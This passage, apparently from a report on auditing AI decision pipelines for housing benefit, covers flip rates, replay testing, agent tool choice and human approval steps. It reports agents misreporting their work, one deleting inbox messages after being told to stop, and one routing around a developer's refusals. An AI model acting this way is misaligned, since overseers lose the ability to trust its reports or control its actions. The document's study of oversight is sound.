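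This experiment compared a summary with the full history, so it measured the effect of summarising rather than of choosing one acceptable summary over another. To get a flip rate, the researchers would have needed to replace the full history with a second compliant summary. The comparison was still useful. After finding the harmful summaries, they revised the prompt to preserve what those summaries had lost, and the agents then performed nearly as well as they had with full histories.

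An earlier study from the same group, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that heavy compression made the agent fail some of the time on some tasks it had solved reliably. Similarly, an applicant's chance of a grant could drop from 95% to 60% because of what a summary left out. A single replay would probably still end in a grant, so the office should replay each version several times and compare the proportion of grants.

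### Components that decide a case together

Changing one component at a time can miss a choice that several components make together. Suppose the office adds a check on proof of identity and another on the tenancy agreement. Each checker must reject "unsatisfactory" evidence, and a single rejection means a refusal. An applicant sends slightly blurred scans of both documents, and each checker rejects the scan it receives, although it could reasonably have accepted it. Changing only one checker's decision would still leave the application refused.

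If the auditor changes only the identity checker's answer or only the tenancy checker's, the other checker still rejects the application, so both components score zero. Yet the applicant would have received the grant if both had accepted the scans. To discover this, the auditor has to change both answers in the same run, which is called joint replay.

A slightly larger case shows how to divide the influence. An applicant's last three payslips show £1,700, £1,200 and £900. The average is £1,267, just above the threshold, and the office refuses the application. Three components could have done something else within their instructions:

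- The summariser could have mentioned a letter from the employer confirming that the applicant's shorter hours are permanent.
- The income calculator could have used the latest month instead of the average.
- The rule retriever could have returned a provision for disregarding pay from hours that the applicant no longer works.

The recommender proposes a grant only if it learns that the change is permanent and also has either the lower income figure or the provision. Joint replay gives these results:

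| Components that change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Any one alone | Refusal |
| Calculator and retriever | Refusal |
| Summariser and calculator | Grant |
| Summariser and retriever | Grant |
| All three | Grant |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, uses this table to calculate a share for each component. The three components can be changed one after another in six different orders, and a component's share is the fraction of those orders in which its change turns the refusal into a grant. The summariser's change does this in the four orders where it doesn't come first. In the other two, the second change does it, which is the calculator's in one order and the retriever's in the other. The summariser's share is therefore 4/6, and the calculator and the retriever get 1/6 each. Political scientists measure a voter's power on a committee in the same way, by counting how often that voter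 turns a losing side into a winning one. In the case of the blurred scans, the two checkers would get half each.

Shah tested a version of this method on an artificial process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step almost nothing, which is close to the correct answer. Passing tests on artificial processes is only a minimum requirement, because real pipelines are messier.

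To test whether a component's choice changes the outcome, the auditor must replace its output with a different one rather than delete the component. *SkillShapley* (2026) warns that removing a step from an assembly-line process may cause every later step to fail, so the step gets a high score merely for being necessary. An income calculator would score high by that method even if it had no latitude in what it produced.

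The number of runs required is another limit. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five agent components and finds that planning lowered accuracy on average. With one alternative for each component, the office's original seven components have 128 combinations per file, and a pipeline with twenty has more than a million. Shah's method samples orders at random to reduce the number of runs.

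Shapley values describe how influence divides among components, but the office also needs to know how many applicants the whole pipeline exposes. Small flip rates add up across steps. Five components with independent flip rates of 1% would together expose about 4.9% of cases (1 − 0.99⁵), or 490 applicants a year. An office that ignored every component with a flip rate below 2% would miss all of these applicants. Independence is unlikely, however. The total could be as low as 1% if the same applicants are exposed at every step, or above 5% if components have joint effects. The safest approach is to vary all the components together and count the changed outcomes.

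### What a sample can rule out

An office that finds no flips in 300 independent replays may still have a true rate as high as about 1%, or 100 affected applicants a year. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated runs of one component. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or ten applicants, takes about 3,000 files. Replaying 30 files ten times each isn't equivalent to replaying 300 files, because it provides information about only 30 applicants.

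Small groups are especially easy to miss. Suppose all the flips occur among 100 applicants who live in shared houses, and the choice changes the result for 14 of them. A random sample of 300 files would include about three of these applicants and would show no flips about two times in three. Replaying all 100 of their files would take a third as much work and would almost certainly reveal the problem. The office therefore has to think about who might be at risk before it draws a sample.

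Adding more files also can't correct for substitute summaries written by models with the same tendencies, so the office needs the same safeguards here as in its test for latitude.

### Research on which step caused a failure

Most published research on the influence of individual steps starts from failed runs, and the usual task is to identify the responsible agent and step from the run's record. On Who&When, a benchmark introduced in 2025, the best method at first identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the best models they tested found the right step 52% of the time in short runs (9 steps on average) and 39% of the time in long runs (29 steps on average). Specialised training also helps. In *ReCast*,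 Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on a language model's internal signals and beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 percentage points on the short runs and 9.19 on the long ones. An office still could not rely on a model to read its records and find the decisive component.

The accuracy figures also depend on how researchers label the correct step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined customer-service agents that often failed by giving up early. Researchers conventionally label the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of runs. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step that replay could confirm as the point after which success was impossible. On failures with such a step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

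Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. The 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro* come from exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the faulty step is known. However, the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one set of runs the agent wrote no reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

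*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts also disagree about which step was faulty, in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two analysts blame different steps because one expects the agents to search the web first and the other thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. They disagree about what the task permitted, but a benchmark with one correct answer per run marks one of them wrong. For the housing office, such a disagreement would be a reason to check whether the instruction allowed more than one approach.

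Even a perfect method of attributing failures would not measure a flip rate. Failure attribution tests whether the task succeeds when a bad output is replaced with a good one, whereas the flip rate compares two acceptable outputs. A refusal based on a compliant summary may pass all of the office's checks, in which case a study of failures would not include it. Conversely, a program that misapplies a fixed rule about income may clearly cause a failure, even though the rule left no room for choice.

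A successful repair also doesn't identify where a failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would fix the outcome, so either step counts as a correct answer under their score. Benchmarks based on the earliest decisive error have only one correct answer.

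Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead places responsibility on whichever component receives and uses an output, since that component could have refused it. This works when the receiver can see that something is wrong. The recommender can reject a summary that contradicts itself, but it cannot know that a 200-word summary has left out a letter. Replay would trace the changed outcome to the omission, even though the recommender acted on the summary.

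### How much a changed outcome matters

The flip rate counts every changed outcome equally. A component that decides whether payments arrive on a Monday or a Thursday might have a flip rate of 30% and bother hardly anyone, while the summariser's 1.8% includes people who get no help with their rent. The office should report the kinds of change separately, because a single average would hide a few serious changes among many trivial ones.

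It also matters whether anyone can undo the result. If the office refuses an application and reverses the refusal a month later, it can pay the missing rent, but it may not be able to restore a tenancy that has ended. In the live part of Canale and Soulis's experiment, a supervising model reviews the agent's work just before each action that cannot be undone, such as a refund or an email. The housing office could likewise concentrate its checks just before a refusal goes out.

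Appeals offer limited protection, and a low number of them is poor evidence of a low flip rate. An applicant who never sees the summary doesn't know that it left out the employer's letter. Even an applicant who finds out may struggle to point to a broken rule, because the summary was written as instructed. The best argument on appeal is that the office overlooked relevant evidence, which requires someone to go back to the full file. People who received a grant because of a favourable summary have no reason to appeal, though they may be asked to repay it if a later review goes the other way.

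### Where to set a threshold

The legal doctrine doesn't imply a threshold for the flip rate. Judges ask whether a rule leaves the official a choice, and sometimes what kind of choice, but not how often the choice changes the result. A component with a flip rate of 0.1% still makes a consequential decision for ten of the office's applicants each year. A threshold helps the office decide when to spend money on a tighter instruction or an extra review, which depends on the cost and the harm.

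Suppose it takes a caseworker 20 minutes to compare a summary with the full file. Checking the 1,000 applicants with irregular incomes would take about 333 hours and cover 140 of the flips, or 2.4 hours for each affected person. Checking everyone else would take 3,000 hours and cover 40, or 75 hours each. Most offices would probably do the first and look for a cheaper way to help the remaining 40, such as rewriting the summariser's instruction to require any evidence of a change in income. (The calculation assumes that the caseworker would notice what is missing.)

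A percentage can also mislead when the number of applicants grows. One per cent is 100 people in this office but 10,000 in a national scheme with a million applicants, so it makes sense to set a limit on the number of people affected as well. The office should choose its limits before it sees the results, and apply them to the groups most at risk and to the whole pipeline. It should also compare them with the top of the estimated range, which is about 3% for the summariser. An office with a 2% limit could therefore not yet say that the summariser meets it.

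AI statutes that depend on how much a system influences a decision set their own tests for how much influence is enough. A flip rate can be evidence under such a test, but an organisation can't substitute its own threshold for the legal one.

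## Agents that choose their own steps and tools

Suppose the housing-benefit office replaces its seven-step workflow with a single agent. The agent receives a goal, "Decide this application under the regulations and tell the applicant the result", and a set of tools. It can open the documents in the file, search the office's records, search the regulations, run the income calculator, send the applicant a question, record a grant or a refusal, and send the decision letter. The agent chooses which tools to use, in what order and how often.

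In the workflow, an auditor could look for choices inside the seven components. The agent also chooses which tools to call and in what order, so the auditor has to examine those choices too.

### Eight points where the agent chooses

Consider an applicant whose last three payslips show £1,300, £1,250 and £1,150. The office's records also hold a letter from the employer, filed under "employment", which confirms that the applicant's shorter hours are permanent. The goal leaves the agent something to settle at eight points:

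| Choice point | What the agent settles in this case |
|---|---|
| Reading the instruction | Whether deciding the application includes looking for evidence that the applicant did not attach |
| Planning | Whether to examine everything, or to stop at the first ground for refusal |
| Choosing a tool | Whether to search the records or write to the applicant |
| Filling in arguments | Whether to search for "payslip" or "employment" |
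| Judging a result sufficient | Whether three payslips are enough evidence of income |
| Retrying | Whether to search again in other words |
| Asking | Whether to ask why the applicant's pay is falling |
| Stopping | When to record a decision |

Many of these choices make no difference in a given case, and a written rule can settle any of them in advance. Some are easy to overlook because the agent can make them by doing nothing. For example, a list of the agent's actions does not include a search it never ran.

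A tool can be ministerial even though the decision to call it is not. The income calculator has one right answer for any set of payslips, but the agent chooses which payslips to enter. If it enters all three, the calculator returns an average of £1,233, which is above the £1,200 threshold, but if it enters only the latest, the result is £1,150, which is below. Unless the regulations specify the period, the agent's choice of payslips decides the case. That choice is like the appointment in *Marbury*, while the calculation is like the delivery of the commission. An auditor who tests only the calculator will find no fault.

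### What agency law expects of an agent

The common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has rules for agents working from incomplete instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies these rules to AI. In its main example, a user tells an agent to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, what transactions are acceptable, which customers to approach or how to market to them, so the agent has to use its discretion to pursue the goal.

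Longer instructions would help only up to a point. Kolt relies on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American agency law, which notes that even an agent with detailed, unambiguous instructions must decide what to do when the time comes. Principals, who give the instructions, sometimes leave gaps on purpose. They may expect the agent to know more when it acts, or be unable to list every contingency.

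The *Restatement* requires an agent to infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants, and in some circumstances the agent must ask for clarification. A duty of loyalty also forbids agents from exploiting gaps in their instructions for their own benefit or someone else's. In Dworkin's terms, the agent has weak discretion. If the housing agent treated "decide this application" as permission to refuse everyone who forgot to attach a document, it would misread the instruction, and the office could not defend the result as one of several acceptable readings.

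Kolt suggests building AI agents that are uncertain about their principal's goals and therefore ask questions more often. But Kolt acknowledges that with each question, the principal has to do some of the work they wanted to hand over.

Agency law helps the applicant less, because the agent's principal is the office. If the office wants quick decisions, loyalty to it could favour running one search instead of three. The applicant's protection has to come from the law on what the office must consider. The agent's instruction should therefore state those duties, since the agent could reasonably read the office's wishes as not including them.

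### Whether models know when to ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about tasks involving files, calendars, messages, purchases and the like. Each scenario gave an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the action could be undone. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash or deletes it permanently.

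Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and the models matched the majority label in 51% to 73% of cases. Pochampally shows that this kind of score can mislead. To demonstrate this, Pochampally looked at the scenarios and then wrote a crude rule that checks for certain risk words. The rule matched the students' labels 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, although its output changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The model with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs where the consequences of a mistake became more serious.

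The students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Under the standard for testing components, disagreement among competent readers is a sign of latitude, so both acting and asking may have been permissible in many of the other 77.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The experiment can't identify the cause because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the tasks never mentioned permission. It does show that an office shouldn't rely on a model's answers about what it would do, so the auditor has to watch the model working.

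Three of the models scored between 97% and 100% on additional cases where a written policy determined whether to act or ask. The scenarios were artificial and fairly simple, but if the office wants the agent to write to every applicant whose pay has fallen for two months in a row, an explicit rule will probably work much better than an instruction to ask "when appropriate".

### Requirements that nobody stated

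An agent can also fail to check something the user would have expected it to. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's earphones, one earbud each. The phone's sound balance is set far to the right, so whoever has the left earbud would hear very little. The request doesn't mention the balance, but the agent can discover it by reading the audio settings.

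The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure doesn't measure how often agents fail ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and they did not let the agents ask questions. Newer models may also do better. The more useful finding comes from 156 partly successful runs, in which one recurring problem was that agents acted on what they first saw without looking for more. The result depends on whether the agent reads the audio settings, even though reading them changes nothing on the phone.

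Users report a wide range of such problems. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, and used a language model to find descriptions of agents departing from what users expected. They sorted 6,623 of these descriptions into 23 categories, several of which correspond to the housing agent's choice points:

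| Choice point | Reported failure | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the instruction | Acting on things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Planning | Planning work that the user didn't want | 1.8% |
| Asking | Taking a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking | Asking when the user expected the agent to proceed | 1.2% |
| Retrying | Carrying on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Stopping | Handing back the task unfinished | 4.5% |

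Another 13% of the descriptions concern agents that ignored an explicit instruction, which is an error rather than a permissible choice. The shares aren't failure rates. Mittal and colleagues showed example failures to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered, and the resulting ranking had no relation to the one from Reddit. Participants also rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

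None of the 23 categories covers an agent that runs a reasonable search and misses evidence that another reasonable search would have found. The closest category is handing back a task unfinished. This gap is understandable because the categories come from complaints, and people rarely complain about a document they don't know the agent missed.

### How models choose between tools

When several tools could do the same job, a model's choice may depend on things that have nothing to do with the job. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, built ten groups of five interchangeable online services, such as weather forecasts and translation, and gave seven models 100 requests for each group. They rotated the list so that every service appeared first once for each request. They then measured how far the choices were from an even split:

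δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of tools, and Pᵢ is the share of requests for which the model picks tool i. If a model picks one of five tools half the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time, δ is ½ × (0.30 + 4 × 0.075) = 0.30, so 30% of the picks would have to move to make the split even. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated δ once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, and averaged the two. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.38.

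The strongest influence identified in the *BiasBusters* experiment was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request. An earlier paper, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), reports that some edits to a description made models use the tool up to ten times as often. Most of the models in the *BiasBusters* experiment favoured the same services, another example of the shared habits that can hide latitude.

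If the services are interchangeable, these preferences affect their sellers more than the user. When the tools differ, the preferences affect the user too. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools and varied the descriptions. Adding praise such as "world-class" raised a tool's share of the picks by about 43 percentage points. When the two descriptions were identical, the tool listed first had a share about 72 points higher.

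The models never picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language, but they did pick praised tools whose numerical limits were too low. One task needed 15 sources, and the models could use a search tool that returned 5 results or one that returned 20. Praising the smaller tool raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of picking it from 8% to 68% of trials, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0% to 43%. Those picks were errors, since five results could not satisfy the request. In an earlier exploratory experiment, the task called only for broad coverage, and the tools returned 5 or 10 results. Three of the four models tested picked the smaller, praised tool in 75% to 100% of trials. Those picks were closer to latitude than to error, because the request did not rule out five results.

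The housing agent could face the same choice between two ways of searching the records. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest filtering out unsuitable tools and picking at random among the rest, which is fair to the suppliers. But the search determines what evidence the agent sees, so picking it at random would make the applicant's result depend on chance. The office would do better to always use the same tool, or to require both searches. In Wang's experiment, listing each tool's limits in separate fields and removing the sales language led both models to pick the adequate search tool every time.

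### What the risk labels describe

Developers do label the things agents can do, but mainly by the damage an action could cause. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts. A developer can attach four hints to a tool, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains in a post about their use:

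| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if the developer gives none | What software may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | Could it delete or overwrite something? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes | Treat the output with suspicion |

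The assumed answers are cautious, but the hints are not guaranteed to be true. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, documentation for one of the protocol's programming kits, warns that software should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted source.

OpenAI's *Reference* for ChatGPT requires developers to supply three of the hints (repeatability is optional). A tool counts as read-only if it "only retrieves or computes information" and doesn't create, change, delete or send data outside the conversation. One example is a tool that analyses a user's file without modifying it. By that definition, the summariser in the housing-benefit office is read-only, and so is the recommender, which computes a proposed refusal but changes nothing.

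OpenAI also has a flag that marks an action as "consequential". According to *Production notes on GPT Actions*, setting the flag to true makes ChatGPT ask the user before every use, and setting it to false lets the user choose "always allow". If the developer doesn't set it, ChatGPT treats every request as consequential except GET requests, the standard web requests for data. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. Microsoft uses the same flag in its 365 Copilot assistant and advises developers to set it to true for any action with side effects in an outside system.

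The flag is becoming less important at OpenAI because it belongs to custom GPTs, which the company plans to retire. For most affected business customers, the retirement is due to start on 11 December 2026. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* says custom actions won't transfer automatically to the replacement plugins.

Both systems describe what a tool does to the world. Neither indicates whether the agent had a choice about the call, or whether another choice would have changed someone's outcome:

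| Call by the housing agent | Risk label | Did the agent have a choice? | Could a different choice change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the records for "payslip" | Read-only | Yes, the search term | Yes, it could find the employer's letter |
| Run the calculator on three payslips | Read-only | Yes, if no rule fixes the period | Yes |
| Save a working note | Changes data | Yes, the wording | No, if nobody relies on the note |
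| Send the letter after recording a refusal | Changes data, consequential | No | There is no choice to change |

The search is treated as harmless, although it determines what evidence the agent sees. The letter gets the closest attention, even though everything has been decided by that point.

Developers designed the labels for a different purpose, so this is not a fault in them. Someone who lets an agent use a computer has good reason to want a warning before it deletes files. A wrong search is usually easier to repeat than a deletion is to undo, but somebody has to realise that the search needs repeating. The Model Context Protocol post also acknowledges that no label on a single tool can describe the risk of a whole session. A tool for searching emails may be safe or dangerous depending on what other tools the agent has. The post makes this point about theft of private data, but it also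 applies to evidence, because a narrow search matters more if the agent can then refuse an application.

People make the same assumption about filtering when they assign work to agents. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman et al., 2026) proposes that for high-stakes choices a person should make the final judgement and the agent's role should be "limited to pre-filtering". But the agent's role is limited only if the person can recover what it left out.

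The protocol lets developers attach custom information to a tool, so the office could add its own label to every tool that selects evidence. Whenever the agent called a labeled tool, the office's software would save the complete list of results, including those the agent did not open. An auditor could use the label to see where to look, but not to determine whether a particular call involved a choice, because that depends on the instruction and the case.

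### Finding the choices in an agent's log

To find the choices that a tool label can't reveal, an auditor can work through the log of a finished case:

1. Collect the instruction, the list of tools as the agent saw it, and every call with its arguments and full result.
2. At each step, ask what else the instruction permitted, including a different search, a question to the applicant, or another step before stopping.
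3. Mark the steps where a competent caseworker would accept at least one of the alternatives.
4. Replay each marked step with the alternative, using restarts with the original action as the baseline.

The log should record the order and wording of the tool list because both can affect which tool the agent picks. The software that runs the tools should write the log, rather than the agent. In about 10% of the descriptions that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent had misreported its actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

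An agent can help by flagging its own choices. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a software-development system in which an agent that needs a decision above its authority files a "decision request" with a proposal and a reason. A separate program, which follows fixed rules and uses no language model, keeps the affected work from counting as verified until somebody answers. Grabowski added the requests because an agent in an early run had departed from the rules and explained itself in text that no automatic check covered. Such requests still miss any choice that the agent doesn't recognise as one.

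For the applicant with falling pay, the marked log might look like this:

| Step | What the agent did | Permissible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the three payslips | None |
| 2 | Searched the records for "payslip" | Search for "employment", which finds the letter |
| 3 | Ran the calculator on all three payslips | Use only the latest, if no rule fixes the period |
| 4 | Searched the regulations for "income threshold" | Also search for "change of income" |
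| 5 | Recorded a refusal | Ask the applicant about the fall in pay first |
| 6 | Sent the letter | None |

The auditor would replay steps 2 to 5. If the search for "employment" leads to a grant in eight of ten runs, and restarting with the original search leads to a grant in one of ten, then the choice of search term had a large effect on this applicant's chances. Yet the search would have counted as harmless under every risk label.

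Replaying an agent requires more than replaying a workflow does. The log contains results only for the calls the agent made, so it can't be used to replay a search the agent didn't run. For that, the office needs a working copy of its records as they stood on the day, or a simulator. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used a language model to simulate the phone in their tests, and repeated sequences of actions gave consistent results 98.6% of the time. That may be good enough for exploring alternatives, but the auditor should confirm any important finding on real records.

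Step 5 also needs the applicant's answer, which the log lacks. A stock reply may not work. Pochampally continued 227 runs that had ended in a question by replying "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then carried out the action 97.5% of the time when it had asked a simple question about permission, but only a third of the time when it had asked about timing, because "yes" did not answer that question. The auditor should therefore write a reply based on what the office now knows about the applicant, and try more than one if the facts are uncertain.

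### When one changed step alters the rest

Changing an early step can alter every later one. If the agent finds the employer's letter at step 2, it may look up the rules on changed hours, run the calculator twice and write to the employer. The new run might have eleven steps instead of six, and steps 3 to 5 of the old run may have no counterpart in it. The web-browsing runs described earlier diverged this way.

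Forcing the agent to repeat its original later steps would make the two runs easier to compare, but the result would mean little, because an agent that had just read that the applicant's hours are permanently shorter would have to act as if it hadn't.

It is more sensible to let the agent continue freely and state what the comparison measures. The difference in how often the agent grants the application is the combined effect of the new search and everything the agent did because of it. This is the right quantity for the applicant, who would have received the result of the whole run. It is less useful to a designer who wants to know what to fix, because the new search may also have returned other documents that affected the result. To separate these effects, the auditor can keep the original search and add only the letter to its results. If the agent then grants the application about as often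 as it did with the new search, the missing letter explains the difference.

It also helps the auditor to work backwards from the last marked step, after which little can change. If asking the applicant at step 5 would have led to a grant, the office could correct the result there, whatever the agent had searched for at step 2. But a choice that had no effect on the original route may matter on another. For example, the period that the agent enters into the calculator might make no difference until the agent has found a provision about recent changes in income.

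No auditor can try every route, because each new route brings more choices. The office can learn more by grouping its replays by type of choice across many applicants. If changing the search terms often changes the result but changing the calculator period rarely does, the office knows to deal with the search terms first.

The office could then require the agent to open every document held under the applicant's name before it records a refusal. The *DelegationBench* results on written policies suggest that a current model would usually follow such a rule, and ordinary code could check the log to confirm that it did. Each such rule makes the agent more like the workflow it replaced and gives more of the judgement to whoever writes the rules. That trade-off is probably a good one for a step that often decides whether someone gets help with the rent.

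## Whether a human approval step restores judgement

Organisations often respond to worries about an automated pipeline by having a person approve the result. In the housing-benefit office, that person is the caseworker. The instruction leaves the caseworker plenty of choice, which they may or may not use.

Suppose the caseworker spends 90 seconds on each of the 10,000 applications, or 250 hours a year, and overturns 1% of the proposals. The screen shows the proposal and the 200-word summary, while the payslips and letters are in another program.

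### Four tests for an approver

An auditor can examine the caseworker much like any other component:

| Test | What to check | The invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the approver refuse, and does the outcome wait until then? | Yes, but each overturn needs a written explanation, which takes 15 minutes |
| Evidence | Can the approver see the original documents? | Yes, by opening a second program |
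| Time | Is there enough time to use them? | 90 seconds, when comparing a summary with the full file takes 20 minutes |
| Record | Does the approver ever depart from the proposal, and why? | 100 times a year, with reasons on file |

On paper, the caseworker passes three of the four tests. In practice, overturning one decision takes as long as approving ten, and reading the summary alone takes most of a minute at an ordinary speed. The caseworker has access to the original evidence but almost never has time to open it.

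The software also has to enforce the person's authority. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop. A refusal can also cover less than the person intended. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

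### What an approver can catch

One reason to require human approval is that it can catch errors. A person at the end of the chain can notice something that no earlier component was assigned to look for, and can phone the applicant to ask about it. The specialists who checked the Home Office's asylum summaries removed 9% of them, so human review can work when the reviewer has the source and enough time to check it.

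The other part is accountability. An applicant can complain about an official's decision, and a manager can ask the official to explain it. Nobody can usefully do this with a recommender. Someone who has to sign a refusal also has a reason to take care over it.

The main objection is that the approver works from what the earlier components passed on. If the summariser has left out the employer's letter about shorter hours, the proposed refusal is consistent with the summary, and even a more conscientious caseworker who read the same screen three times would approve it. Accountability is also misplaced, because the caseworker answers for an omission that the screen did not show, while whoever set the 90 seconds and designed the screen does not.

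*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in customer service agents. In one simulated case, a customer played by a language model wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose from a pending order. The shop's system could cancel only whole orders. One version of the agent explained this, and the customer decided to leave the order alone. Another version, which had to write private reasoning before each step, never mentioned the restriction and only asked for the reason for cancelling. The customer gave a reason and confirmed. This confirmation was a small version of a human approval step, and it was worthless because the customer did not know that only whole orders could be cancelled.

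To measure how much such omissions matter, the researchers matched 214 failed runs with successful runs of the same task. In each failed run, they found the last point where the customer could still affect the agent's first change to an order or booking, and rewrote the agent's message there to include facts that only the successful run had disclosed. When the first change had been wrong, this corrected it 11.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. The facts most often missing were rules about what was possible and corrections of the customer's mistaken beliefs.

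The effect is real but modest. By the end of the task, the added facts had rescued 20.3% of the failed runs, barely more than the 19.0% rescued by the extra wording. The agents also ran on older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. Missing information therefore probably explains a minority of bad approvals, but more careful approvers can't fix those. Telling the agent to disclose such facts before asking for a decision helped somewhat. With private reasoning required, the GPT-4o agent's success rate rose from 52.3% to 57.6%.

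### Why a 1% overturn rate proves nothing

Critics of the office might point to the 1% and say that the caseworker rubber-stamps everything. The office might reply that the recommender is nearly always right. The figure fits both accounts. If e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the caseworker catches, and f the share of correct proposals that the caseworker overturns by mistake, then

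overturn rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

and very different offices arrive at the same 1%:

| Situation | Wrong proposals | Caught | Correct proposals overturned | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate recommender, careful caseworker | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor recommender, deferential caseworker | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Caseworker who overturns files at random | 500 | 5 | 95 | 590 |

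A high overturn rate would be no better evidence of care, since f could account for most of it. Setting the caseworker a 5% target would therefore be a bad idea.

### Separating agreement from deference

To find c, the office can plant files whose correct result it already knows. Suppose it mixes 100 wrong proposals into the year's work and intercepts the decisions on them before they take effect. In 50 of them, the mistake is visible on the screen. For instance, the summary lists an income of £1,100, but the proposal puts it above the £1,200 threshold. In the other 50, the summary omits a document that changes the result. The caseworker catches 40 of the first kind and 2 of the second.

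The office couldn't tell what went wrong from the overall catch rate of 42%. The 80% rate shows that the caseworker is reading the screen, but the 4% rate shows that they are not checking the information behind it, and training in vigilance is unlikely to help. The office should also plant some correct proposals to measure f, and keep planted files rare enough that staff don't start looking for them.

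Planted errors only work where a proposal is definitely wrong. If the regulations allow either a grant or a refusal, the office has no error to plant, yet these are the files where judgement matters.

The office needs blind decisions for those files. A second caseworker decides each of 200 ordinary applications from the full file, without seeing the summary or the proposal. Suppose the blind decision matches the proposal in 180 files, while the usual approver accepted the proposal in 198. A panel then examines the 20 files where the blind decision differed and finds that the proposal was wrong in 6, the blind caseworker was wrong in 4, and either result was permissible in 10. Deference therefore explains at most part of the gap between 180 and 198, because in some files the proposal was right and the blind caseworker was wrong.

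The 10 permissible disagreements, 5% of the sample, would correspond to about 500 applicants a year. To find out who decides such cases, the office can run the replay test for the recommender with the caseworker left in the chain. It collects 40 of these cases and gives each to two more caseworkers, showing one a proposed grant and the other a proposed refusal. Suppose that in 34 cases both caseworkers approve the proposal they were shown. If pairs who see no proposal disagree in 12 of the 40, chance alone would match both answers to the proposals in only about 6. The recommender then decides most such cases, and the caseworker's approval changes very little.

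A further variation tests whether caseworkers are deferring to the proposal or lack the information to judge it. They first decide from the summary alone, without seeing the proposal. If their results already match the recommender's, the summary is shaping their decisions. If their results match only after they see the proposal, they are deferring to it.

### How people approve agents' actions

Yan's experiment is the most direct recent evidence on approval. In it, 113 people without a software background went through a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

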